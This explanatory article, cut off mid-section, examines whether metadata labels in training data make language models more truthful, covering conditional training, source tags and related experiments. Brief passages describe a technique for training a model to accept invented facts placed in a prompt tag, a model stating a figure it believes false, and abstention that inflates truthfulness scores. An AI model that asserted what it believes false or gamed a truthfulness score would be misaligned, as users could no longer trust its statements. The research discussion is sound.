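# Can metadata in fine-tuning data make language models more truthful?

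## What it means to add metadata to fine-tuning data

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next. In pre-training, developers train it on a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The finished model writes fluently whether or not it is right. Metadata is information about a training example that is not part of its content, such as its source, its quality, its purpose or how well the evidence supports it. One proposal for making models more truthful is to add such metadata to the fine-tuning examples as labels that the model can read.

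*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on how to develop and govern AI that does not lie, lists imitating "annotated, curated texts" as one way to adapt language modelling for truthfulness. In *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024) still considered it an open question how developers could include a document's author, quality, date and authority in pre-training and later stages. Some fine-tuning data already carry labels for other reasons. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) define metadata as annotations that the model can see but that are not part of the task. Their examples include scores from a reward model (a second model that rates answers), quality and confidence labels, the verdicts of automatic checkers, and instructions that describe a good answer.

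Labels might help because they would supply some of the information that fine-tuning examples leave out. Suppose an example asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest and gives the answer "About 70 °C". The pair shows a model what to say, but not whether the figure is an established fact or somebody's estimate, how it relates to the thin air at the summit, or whether the reader wants it for a quiz or for cooking rice. From a hundred thousand such pairs, a model might learn facts, a habit of working things out, or just a confident tone, and the pairs alone do little to determine which.

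### How fine-tuning works, with and without a label

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90 per cent and 2.3 if it was 10 per cent. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, this trains a model to produce a plausible continuation rather than a true one, and when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks fluent and confident.

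Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same penalty and changes the text. Each example is now a prompt x and a chosen response y, and the loss is

`L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)`

where y_t is the response's token number t and y_<t stands for the response tokens before it. (In practice one usually divides by the number of response tokens, which makes no difference here.) With a label m in front of the response, the loss becomes

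`L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, m, y_<t)`

The response is the same as before. Only the information available for predicting it has changed.

Adding a source label to each answer can change what a model learns. Suppose a dataset repeatedly asks at what temperature water boils on top of Everest. Half the answers come from a physics handbook and say 70 °C, and half come from careless forum posts and say 100 °C. Without labels, the best a model can do is give each figure a probability of one half, for a log-loss penalty of 0.69 per answer. With "Source: handbook" or "Source: forum" in front, it can predict the right figure for each source almost surely, and the penalty drops to nearly zero. The model has then learned both answers, sorted by source, and a user who wants the handbook's answer can put the handbook label in the prompt. Training a model to predict text given a label, so that the label can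 steer it later, is called conditional training. Real datasets rarely repeat one question like this, so the hope is that the model learns how handbooks differ from forums in general and applies that to questions it has never seen.

Truth appears nowhere in either formula, though. Swap the two source labels throughout the dataset and the loss falls exactly as far.

Both formulas also leave out the penalty for the prompt's own tokens, a practice called loss masking. The model still receives those tokens as input, but the training program does not score it on predicting them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: an assistant should learn to write responses rather than predict users' questions, and scoring the prompt can lead the model to memorise prompts. Loss masking is more a convention than a proven optimum. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on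 Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens. The standard setting did not give the best average over five benchmarks in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by about 6.6 per cent on average, in relative terms, but it was picked from 35 settings by its score, so part of the gain is probably luck.

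A developer who adds a label to training data has to decide whether to train the model to predict it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose pre-training texts each began with a line giving content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers trained the model to predict that line as well as the text. After that, they kept the line in the input but excluded it from the loss, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use it.

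### False, dishonest or merely ignorant

"More truthful" needs a definition, because a model can go wrong about Everest in more than one way. *Truthful AI* calls a system truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and undeluded if whatever it believes is true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call the last property accuracy, and find out what a model believes by asking it neutrally several times and checking whether the answers agree. Here is the Everest question answered four ways.

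| The model's answer | Its answer when asked neutrally | Accurate belief? | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 70 °C" | About 70 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "100 °C" | 100 °C | No | Yes | No |
| "100 °C", in an advertisement a user asked for | About 70 °C | Yes | No | No |
| "I don't know" | A different figure each time | No belief | Yes | Yes |

The sincere "100 °C" is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the material it should rest on. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hallucinations that match what the model has learned, because it learned something false, from those that match nothing it has learned, because it made them up. Labels for reliable sources are clearly relevant to falsehoods learned from bad text. It is much harder to see what they would do about the advertisement, where the model has the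 right figure but writes the wrong one. Accuracy and honesty do not always improve together. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60).

Truthfulness here means how far a model avoids asserting falsehoods. Declining to answer does not count against it, so "I don't know" is a truthful answer. Under this definition, even a model that never says anything is perfectly truthful, a loophole that *Truthful AI* points out.

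Factual grounding is the extent to which an answer rests on supplied evidence or the model's own knowledge rather than on a plausible guess. A model that guesses 70 °C and happens to be right has made a true statement with no grounding. Kenthapadi and colleagues use "grounding" more narrowly, for answers in which every claim can be traced to a document the user specified. By their definition, even a correct, well-supported claim is ungrounded if it disagrees with those documents.

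### The same example, four times

With the terms in place, the Everest pair can take a label in several forms.

| Version | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest? | About 70 °C. |
| Fact label | The question, then: "Status: established fact. Source: physics handbook." | About 70 °C. |
| Labelled reasoning | The question | "Retrieval: air pressure on the summit is about a third of that at sea level. Causal reasoning: water boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure of the air, so it boils at a lower temperature there. Synthesis: about 70 °C." |
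| Statement of purpose | The question, then: "Purpose: give a figure the evidence supports, and say so if there is none." | About 70 °C. |

The names of the reasoning steps come from *MR-Align* (2025), which sorts the steps of a model's reasoning under 15 labels, including retrieval, causal reasoning, synthesis and self-verification. The versions could plausibly teach different things. The fact label gives the claim's status but no reason for it. The labelled reasoning gives the reason, which would also help with the boiling point on Mont Blanc. The statement of purpose adds no physics. If it helps, it does so by making some answers, such as a confident guess, a poor fit for the stated task.

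### Who supplies the label

In the second and fourth versions, the label is an input label: it is in the text the model reads before answering, and its loss is masked. In the third version, the labels are output labels, which are part of the response, so the model has to learn to write them. The kind of information a label contains doesn't determine where it goes, so a developer could also put the fact label in the response, or the names of the reasoning steps in the prompt as an outline.

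An output label written before the answer adds a term to the loss:

`L = −log p(m | x) − Σ log p(y_t | x, m, y_<t)`

The model must now choose the label from the question alone, then give an answer that fits it. If it writes "Status: established fact" before every answer, the label doesn't distinguish established facts from other claims. Because a model writes from left to right, a label that follows an answer can't affect that answer as the model produces it, though training on such labels might still change the model's weights in a useful way.

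What the label can do also depends on what happens at test time, when somebody puts a new question to the finished model.

Users' questions often come without a label such as "Source: physics handbook". An input label then helps only if training with it has improved the model's answers to unlabelled questions. The formula for L with m does not guarantee this, because it scores only predictions made with the label present. Developers therefore tend to mix in examples without a label. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) does so in pre-training, with nine labelled documents for every unlabelled one.

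The user or the company running the model can also fix the label in advance, attaching "Status: established fact" to every question before there is an answer to check. The label described an existing text during training, but now it acts as a request, and a model may comply even if it knows nothing about the subject. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model, for use in safety tests, to accept any fact placed in a tag in its prompt. Each training document was preceded by a masked tag containing a fact, usually an invented one, which the document took for granted. The model was then tested on invented facts that were not in the training data. After training on ten thousand facts, it acted on the tagged fact without citing the tag on 86 per cent of simple questions, against 9 per cent for the original model. The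 tag worked as intended, and it led the model to make false statements.

The remaining possibility is that the model produces the label itself. The label's value then depends on how well the model can judge its own answer. Some evidence suggests that models can learn to do this. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained on synthetic reasoning that marks individual claims as confident or uncertain. When most of the markers in the reasoning were uncertain, three of the four models then made about 15 to 20 per cent fewer factual claims. In all but the smallest models, the markers also correlated with how many of the claims were correct. The markers are therefore useful as a warning to the reader, but the correlation does not show whether writing them improves the answers.

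### Where a gain could come from

If a model fine-tuned on labelled examples makes fewer false statements than one fine-tuned on plain examples, the labels are only one possible cause.

A model trained on labelled examples may improve because the examples are better text, not because of the labels. Whoever grades examples for reliability is likely to fix or drop bad ones along the way. The choice of text can affect the result even without labels. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which used none, models often became more factual after training on text they had generated and judged factual themselves than after training on verified text. The labelled text may also be better only in the sense that it is closer to the test, which is a concern with any single benchmark. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced a popular benchmark, cautions that a high score does not imply truthfulness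 in a specialised domain.

Any improvement may come simply from the extra text. The labelled reasoning in the Everest example is several times as long as the plain answer and contains two extra pieces of physics. A model that trains on it sees more facts, and at test time it writes out more intermediate steps before giving a figure. All of this would be true without the labels "Retrieval", "Causal reasoning" and "Synthesis".

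A more cautious style can also be mistaken for knowledge. After training on many labels that mark claims as weakly supported, a model asked for the boiling point of water on top of Everest might answer "probably around 100 °C" where it used to answer "100 °C". A lenient grader would accept the hedged answer, even though the figure is just as wrong as before. The hedge does have some value, since a reader who sees it will rely less on the figure.

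A model can also give fewer false answers by abstaining. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, then after fine-tuning decline 30 of the questions it used to get wrong and 10 of those it used to get right. Its false answers fall from 40 to 10, and the share of its answers that are correct rises from 60 to 83 per cent, although it has learned nothing about the world and gives ten fewer correct answers. Yang and colleagues devised two scores that, reported together, expose a model that has merely started declining more questions. The prudence score is the share of questions the model previously got wrong or declined, excluding any it now gets right, that it now declines. Here that is 30 out of 40, or 0.75. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions it previously got right that it now declines, which here is 10 out of 60, or 0.17.

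The effect appears in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which fine-tunes models on structured reasoning about conflicting evidence. Its grounding score is an average over 608 answerable questions plus any unanswerable ones that a model answered. The average for a model that seldom refuses can therefore include up to 128 questions for which the evidence is insufficient by design. When the comparison is limited to answerable questions that each model answered, the possible ranges of the original and fine-tuned models' scores overlap in 6 of 12 cases.

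Showing that the labels themselves helped requires an ablation, a comparison run that removes or scrambles one ingredient and keeps the rest. One run uses the same examples and responses with the labels deleted, and another shuffles the labels at random among the examples. If the model with shuffled labels does as well as the model with correct ones, the information in the labels did not help. If it does worse, the labels mattered, though the model may still have used them as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training without being the reason it is right.

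## Source labels in pre-training and in artificial languages

Most experiments with source labels concern pre-training, when a model learns most of what it knows. Few aimed mainly to make models more truthful. Huang and colleagues, for instance, labelled the pre-training text of Step 3.5 Flash because earlier research suggested that labels let a model learn more from the same data. The experiments are still useful here because the researchers controlled which labels a model saw and could then test it with and without them.

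### The mixture behind an unlabelled answer

A model trained on text from many sources, with no labels, learns a blend of them. Write x for the question, y for the answer and m for the source. The blend is

`p(y | x) = Σ p(m | x) p(y | x, m)`

where the sum runs over the sources. The first factor, p(m | x), is the probability that a question worded like this one comes from source m. The second is the probability that source m then gives the answer y.

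Suppose two sources are equally common, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and the question gives no hint of which source it comes from. A model trained without source labels that has learned the mixture perfectly, and samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, is right 65 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4). A model trained with source labels can learn the two sources separately. With the more accurate source's label in the prompt, it is right 90 per cent of the time.

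Without a label, the second model gives each source a probability of one half, because the question contains no evidence about the source, and it is back to 65 per cent. The model has learned what the better source would say, but users don't benefit from that if they leave out the label.

Later training could still change the model's default. If it led the model to treat an unlabelled question as coming from the good source with probability 0.9, the model would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85 per cent of the time. The wording of a question can have the same effect, since textbook phrasing makes a textbook answer more likely. Labels could also improve unlabelled answers by making the model more accurate about what each source says, which is the second factor in the formula.

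The example slightly overstates the benefit of labels, because developers often have a model give its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. If 65 per cent of the text on every question gives the true answer, such a model is always right without labels. Labels matter more when most of the text is false. With nine unreliable texts for every reliable one, the true answer's share falls to 45 per cent, and if the false texts all repeat the same misconception, the unlabelled model repeats it too. Unreliable text may also outnumber reliable text on the web. Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, sorted 10,000 web documents by source and found that most were media and community pages, many of them discussion or opinion, and that few came from academic or government sources.

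### Markers for good and bad text

Conditional training uses the second factor of the formula directly, since the prompt supplies the label. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the pre-training text, based on an automatic score. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens of this text, and at test time they put the "good" marker first. The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Removing the bad documents also helped, but conditional training gave a better trade-off between clean output and general ability, while letting the model learn from the bad text without imitating it.

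Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the faults of web text, but they tested for toxicity, leaked personal information and code that breaks a style guide. Software can detect these three problems from the text alone. The false sentence "Water boils at 100 °C on the summit of Everest" looks like a true one, so marking falsehoods would require a scorer with access to the facts.

They also fine-tuned ordinary models with the markers, on 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. These models wrote much more offensive text than models that had seen the markers from the start. Even 330 million tokens is a lot for fine-tuning.

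### Web addresses and a cooldown

A model that always needs a marker in its prompt is inconvenient to use. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) presents metadata conditioning then cooldown (MeCo), a method that aims to train a model with labels and then let it work without them.

For the first 90 per cent of training, each document starts with a line giving the domain name of the website it came from, such as wikipedia.org. The loss excludes this line. For the last 10 per cent, the cooldown, the documents appear without it. Training otherwise continues on the same schedule.

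The cooldown improved the models' performance when they were tested without addresses. Gao and colleagues used ten benchmarks, mostly of common sense, science and general knowledge. A model with 1.6 billion weights that had seen addresses throughout training averaged 50.3, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. With a cooldown, the average was 56.7. Scattering the same proportion of unlabelled documents throughout training instead worked almost as well (56.4).

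These models trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, hence the headline saving of 33 per cent. The average also rose with two other web collections (by 1.1 and 0.8 points) and at other model sizes, though by only 0.2 points with 600 million weights and 0.6 points with 3 billion and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues ran each configuration once. As a check, they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with three different sets of data, and the average varied little (a standard deviation of 0.1). This check did not measure variation from the first nine tenths of training.

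Adding an address to the prompt still affected the model's scores after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as that of a fictional fact-quiz site, and the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The ordinary model gained only 0.1. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

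When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was again 56.7. The labels therefore only had to show which documents belonged together, not which website they came from. Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses: the model may have identified which groups were worth learning from, or the grouping may have helped it organise the text it was trained on. They did not study how their method interacts with post-training, the later stage that includes fine-tuning.

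### A label that helps a model store facts

The first hypothesis has experimental support. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and estimated how many bits of this information a model had stored. They then mixed in junk biographies until these made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk biographies were drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so each person appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them.

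When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting one special token in front of every useful biography reduced the drop to a factor of 2. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the model with the token stored as much as a model trained on 100 appearances without junk, while a model without the token still stored only a third of that. The model was never told what the token meant, but it could presumably learn this because facts were repeated in the text after the token and not in the rest of the text.

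This is the best evidence that a label can add to what a model knows, not just help it select from what it would have learned anyway. The junk data was about other people, though, and it was neither false nor in conflict with the useful biographies. The token helped the model learn despite a distraction, but this doesn't show whether it would help when two sources disagree about Everest.

### Artificial languages and short prompts

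In real text, nobody knows exactly how much a label reveals about what follows. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* by inventing languages with context-free grammars. Each string starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two or three others, more rules replace each of those, and after five rounds the result is the string that the model reads. Higuchi and colleagues wrote two alternative sets of rules for each round and picked one at random for every string, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Each label reveals the choice made in one round, so five labels identify the grammar completely.

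They trained models from scratch with zero, one, three or five labels in front of the strings. In the labelled runs, they replaced the labels with blanks in half the strings and excluded the labels from the loss. With only blanks at test time, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well on average. The models trained with labels did much better when the labels were present, as expected from the formula.

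Higuchi and colleagues found differences inside the models. To test whether a model had inferred the missing labels from the string, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal values. After five symbols, the probes did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels, but clearly better than chance on the model trained with none. After 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap had disappeared.

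They then gave each model the start of a string and had it write the rest. The table shows how often the completed string obeyed the rules.

| Labels in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the mixture formula. A model that often receives the labels gets good at continuing a string when it knows the grammar, p(y | x, m), but gets less practice at inferring the grammar from the string, p(m | x). This weak inference leads to bad answers on short prompts, which contain few clues to the grammar. When a prompt is long enough to make the grammar obvious, the model benefits from its better knowledge of each grammar.

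The harm is much clearer than the benefit. Results improved by 6 percentage points after 25 symbols and 2 after 50 with three labels, but barely changed at those lengths with five. The explanation is also incomplete. Higuchi and colleagues measured the next-symbol loss at separate positions in the string, and at position five the models' losses were within 0.0001 of each other. It's hard to see why models that predict so similarly would score as differently as 81 per cent and zero when they write a whole string.

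Still, something similar happens with real text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* describes models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Training with web addresses raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it included none. A user who types a single question without examples is closer to the second case.

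### Which labels help, and where to put them

In the same experiments, quality scores and broad labels for topic and format, such as "health" and "knowledge article", did not speed up learning. Adding a quality score to the web address cancelled the gain from the address. The researchers also could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their version scored 46.7 with five worked examples, the same as ordinary training. They point to differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons.

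*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same type of model and data, traced part of the problem to coarse labels. The quality scores had been whole numbers, and the dataset already excluded pages that scored below 3, so only three values remained. Restoring a decimal place raised the average from 46.6 to 47.3. With topic labels, the average rose from 46.7 to 47.3 when a language model described each page freely instead of choosing from 576 combinations of topic and format. Web addresses still did best, at 47.7. Combining them with the finer quality scores sped up early learning but gave no lasting advantage.

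Fan and colleagues also moved the labels to the end of the document and trained the model to predict them. This makes the labels outputs rather than inputs, so any benefit has to come through the weights, for instance because the model learns to track what kind of document it is reading. With detailed topic labels, the model again scored 47.3. With whole-number quality scores, which had not helped when placed before the text, it reached 47.1.

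In one of their comparisons, they put the same five meaningless, made-up tokens in front of most documents, and the average rose to 47.1, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. The model had learned to use the tokens, since it attended to them differently in good and bad documents. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that a label's content matters, and a fair test of a source label needs a comparison run with an empty label as well as one with no label.

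### Factual accuracy, taken separately

Gao and colleagues tested truthfulness, although the result is easy to miss in their ten-task average. *Beyond URLs* and *URLs Help, Topics Guide* report no such test among the benchmarks they use to compare labels. The table gives separate results for two of Gao and colleagues' tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many school and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Each cell gives the score after ordinary training and then the score with MeCo.

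| Model size (weights) | Ten-task average | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.7 → 32.8 | 39.2 → 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7 → 56.7 | 36.1 → 36.3 | 35.2 → 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 59.2 → 59.8 | 39.8 → 39.7 | 38.1 → 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 57.8 → 58.4 | 39.2 → 39.5 | 35.2 → 35.0 |

The average score rose at every model size, but MMLU barely changed, and TruthfulQA improved at only one of the four sizes. At that size, TruthfulQA improved for all three web collections, most of all for the least filtered (7.5 points). But in the comparison of training recipes, the model trained without a cooldown had both the highest TruthfulQA score, 41.0, and the worst average. A model can avoid popular misconceptions because it has learned the facts or because it has learned less of what people say, and the second is a plausible explanation for the 41.0.

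Li and colleagues also found that scores moved in opposite directions when they labelled documents by source, type of content and how long the information stays valid. They trained a model with 300 million weights from scratch on 24 billion tokens. With labels, its average score was 40.8, compared with 38.2 for an unlabelled model, but its TruthfulQA score was 39.5, compared with 41.6. In shorter runs on 8 billion tokens, labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 43.4 to 48.3 for a model of the same size, but lowered it from 49.6 to 43.5 for a model twice as large.

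Putting a label in the prompt had a more regular effect. Li and colleagues continued training Gao and colleagues' model with 1.6 billion weights, using their own labels, and then tested it on TruthfulQA with different source labels in the prompt. It scored 34.8 with a label for short-lived opinion on a personal page, 36.6 with no label, 37.9 with a label for official academic documents and 40.4 with a label for an official list of frequently asked questions. They conclude that the model had learned which sources are reliable, which may be part of the explanation. However, the last two labels both describe lasting, instructional content, and there is no obvious reason to expect a list of frequently asked questions to be more reliable than academic documents. TruthfulQA is itself a list of questions and answers, so the best label may have scored highest because it matched the format.

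A model may respond this way even without labelled training. When Gao and colleagues put an invented fact-checking web address before the TruthfulQA questions, their MeCo model gained 1.6 points and the ordinary model, trained without labels, gained 1.9. Ordinary web text contains many addresses, and a model can learn from it what kind of writing goes with them.

A label can also steer a model away from the truth just as well as toward it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared a model's next-token scores with and without the label "Fashion & Beauty, Personal Blog", then doubled the difference to strengthen the label's influence. With this change, the model generated the claim that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

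*MAPLE* (2026) tests models on questions whose correct answer varies by country, and counts how often a model switches its preferred answer when the country changes. Both models in the comparison saw the country in the prompt, but only one had trained with such labels. Labelled training raised the switching rate from 6.0 to 7.8 per cent in models with 1 billion weights and from 21.4 to 24.1 per cent in models with 3 billion. The gain is small, but here the label supplied information missing from the question, so using it better meant answering more accurately.

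### What might carry over to fine-tuning

A fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, each 300 tokens long, contains 30 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained most of their models on more than five thousand times as much text. Their largest model had 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The difference in the amount of text affects each possible benefit differently.

Of the benefits of source labels, better storage of facts is the least likely to carry over to fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li's token helped a model learn selectively from a large body of text in which each useful fact appeared at least a hundred times. By the time a model is fine-tuned, it already has most of the facts it will ever learn, and a typical fact in the new examples appears once or a few times. An "established fact" label can't help a model recall the air pressure on Everest if the model never learned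 that figure.

Fine-tuning labels are more likely to work by helping a model select between things it already knows. A pre-trained model has been trained on handbooks and forums and can imitate both, so a label might only need to point to a distinction the model has already learned. The ordinary model's response to a fact-checking address suggests this. Korbak and colleagues' results with markers added late in training suggest that the effect may be weaker than with labels from the start, although their models were tiny and they targeted toxicity rather than truthfulness.

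The effect on the short, unlabelled questions that people actually ask is less clear. Higuchi and colleagues' results suggest that heavy labelling could make a model worse at answering them, even if half the examples are unlabelled. But their models had to learn to recognise each grammar from scratch, while a model that enters fine-tuning has already learned to infer what kind of text it is reading. A small labelled dataset might not weaken that ability. Gao and colleagues did not study post-training, and Fan and colleagues call its response to metadata an open question.

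The most promising approach is to change the default, which is how the model answers questions that have no source label. MeCo's cooldown used ordinary web text from every kind of source, so it did not particularly train the model to answer unlabelled questions as a reliable source would. Fine-tuning could do so, because the chosen responses are usually more careful than the web as a whole. In the two-source example, this change is the move from 65 to 85 per cent. But careful responses could shift the default even without labels, so an ablation would be needed to show what the labels add. Fine-tuning a model on both reliable and unreliable sources can show which of them it comes to treat as true.

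## Experiments with labels for reliable, unreliable and false text

A developer might fine-tune a model on a physics handbook and an unreliable forum, labeling each text with its source, in the hope that the model will learn the handbook's claims but not the forum's. Real facts are a poor test of whether this works, because a model that answers correctly may have learned the answer before fine-tuning. Researchers have therefore fine-tuned models on information that was very unlikely to appear in their earlier training data, such as new names for famous people, the lives of invented people and specially written falsehoods. If a model later uses this information, researchers can tell that it came from the fine-tuning data.

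### Random strings as source labels

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Pythia 2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. They replaced most of the names with made-up aliases, so a training example might ask what xyz did and give the answer "queen". Other examples, called definitions, stated whom an alias stood for. Each contained a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, a random string of six characters, served as the source label.

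In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers. Definitions with one tag were always true, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted her. Definitions with a second tag were always false. For example, abc might be defined as Socrates, while the answers about abc described somebody who had lived in the UK.

The second stage contained only definitions that gave new aliases to people who had not appeared in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked questions about these aliases and counted the answers that matched exactly. The remaining 1,040 people served as comparisons. For instance, some had questions but no definitions.

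| Stage | People | Tag on the definition | Definition true? | Questions in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | Reliable | Yes | Yes |
| First | 1,000 | Unreliable | No | Yes |
| Second | 320 | Reliable | Yes | No |
| Second | 320 | Unreliable | Yes | No |
| Second | 320 | Brand-new | Yes | No |

The first stage alone can't show what the tag does. A model would do better with the true definitions even without tags, because they agree with the questions it trains on. The second stage has no questions, so training doesn't reward the model for using one definition and ignoring another. All the definitions in this stage are true, and the tags meant nothing before fine-tuning began. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also drew new tags, aliases and groups of people for each of 20 runs. If the model still learns more from definitions with one familiar tag than from those with the other,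 the cause must be what it learned about the tags in the first stage.

After the second stage, the model answered questions about aliases with the reliable tag better than questions about aliases with the unreliable tag. The training loss was essentially the same for both, so the model had learned to reproduce both sets of definitions equally well but made less use of the set tagged unreliable when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

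They describe the differences as small but significant. On a more direct question, "What is the name of xyz?", accuracy was lower overall but the gap between the tags was wider. The model still absorbed some false information despite the unreliable tag. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition.

The effect depended on how well the tags predicted the truth. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they agreed with the questions. As the tags became more accurate, the gap widened between how much the model absorbed from definitions with each tag. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training questions showed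 which definitions were true. A label that is nearly always right, whether applied by hand or by machine, can therefore lead a model to absorb the remaining errors even when its other training examples contradict them.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is partly because the task requires knowledge that smaller models may lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the UK. They reproduced the result with three other families of language model and, in a much weaker form, with a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. The effect also appeared in an image classifier. When the name came before the alias, the model learned the aliases poorly and the tags made no difference to its answers to the direct question.

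### Why a tag might change what a model learns

One explanation involves gradients. The gradient for a training example is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step of size η on the definition then changes the loss on the question by about

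`ΔL_q ≈ −η (g_d · g_q)`

If the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition word for word without getting better at answering the question. This would explain the equal training losses.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients were indeed better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, but the reason is less clear. Training on small random batches tends to favour weights for which the gradients of different batches agree, and this tendency is weaker with larger batches. The effect of the tags also shrank as the batches grew, and it nearly vanished when one batch held almost the whole dataset. But performance on everything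 else fell too, so the batch-size experiment doesn't establish that this tendency is the cause.

The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways and learn, in the first stage, to retrieve only one kind. In the simplest version, when asked about xyz, the model would recall which tag came with xyz and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this by applying probes to the model's internal values, but could not detect which tag an alias had carried, or even whether the alias had been defined at all. The tag therefore seems to have had its effect while the model was learning the definition, not when it answered the question. That would help users because the benefit wouldn't depend on putting a label in the prompt.

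On the direct question about names, however, the model did better on aliases with the brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. The reliable tag came out ahead again when they merged the two stages into one. Based on the two-stage result, training may have taught the model to discount the unreliable source without giving the reliable source any advantage over an unknown one. If so, the method would be of little use to a developer who wanted a model to learn *more* from a handbook.

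Experiments that use random strings as tags also don't show what a meaningful label would do. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person had lived.

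### Teaching a model to cite its training data

The probes found no trace of the tag in these experiments. A more ambitious plan is to have the model remember where it learned each fact and give the source with its answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people. Every document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's last names, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document, although the training data included shuffled copies of the documents.

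Khalifa and colleagues first continued the pre-training of a model with 1.1 billion weights on the documents and their identifiers. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. For a question x, a response r and a document identifier c, the loss is

`L = −log p(r | x) − log p(c | r, x)`

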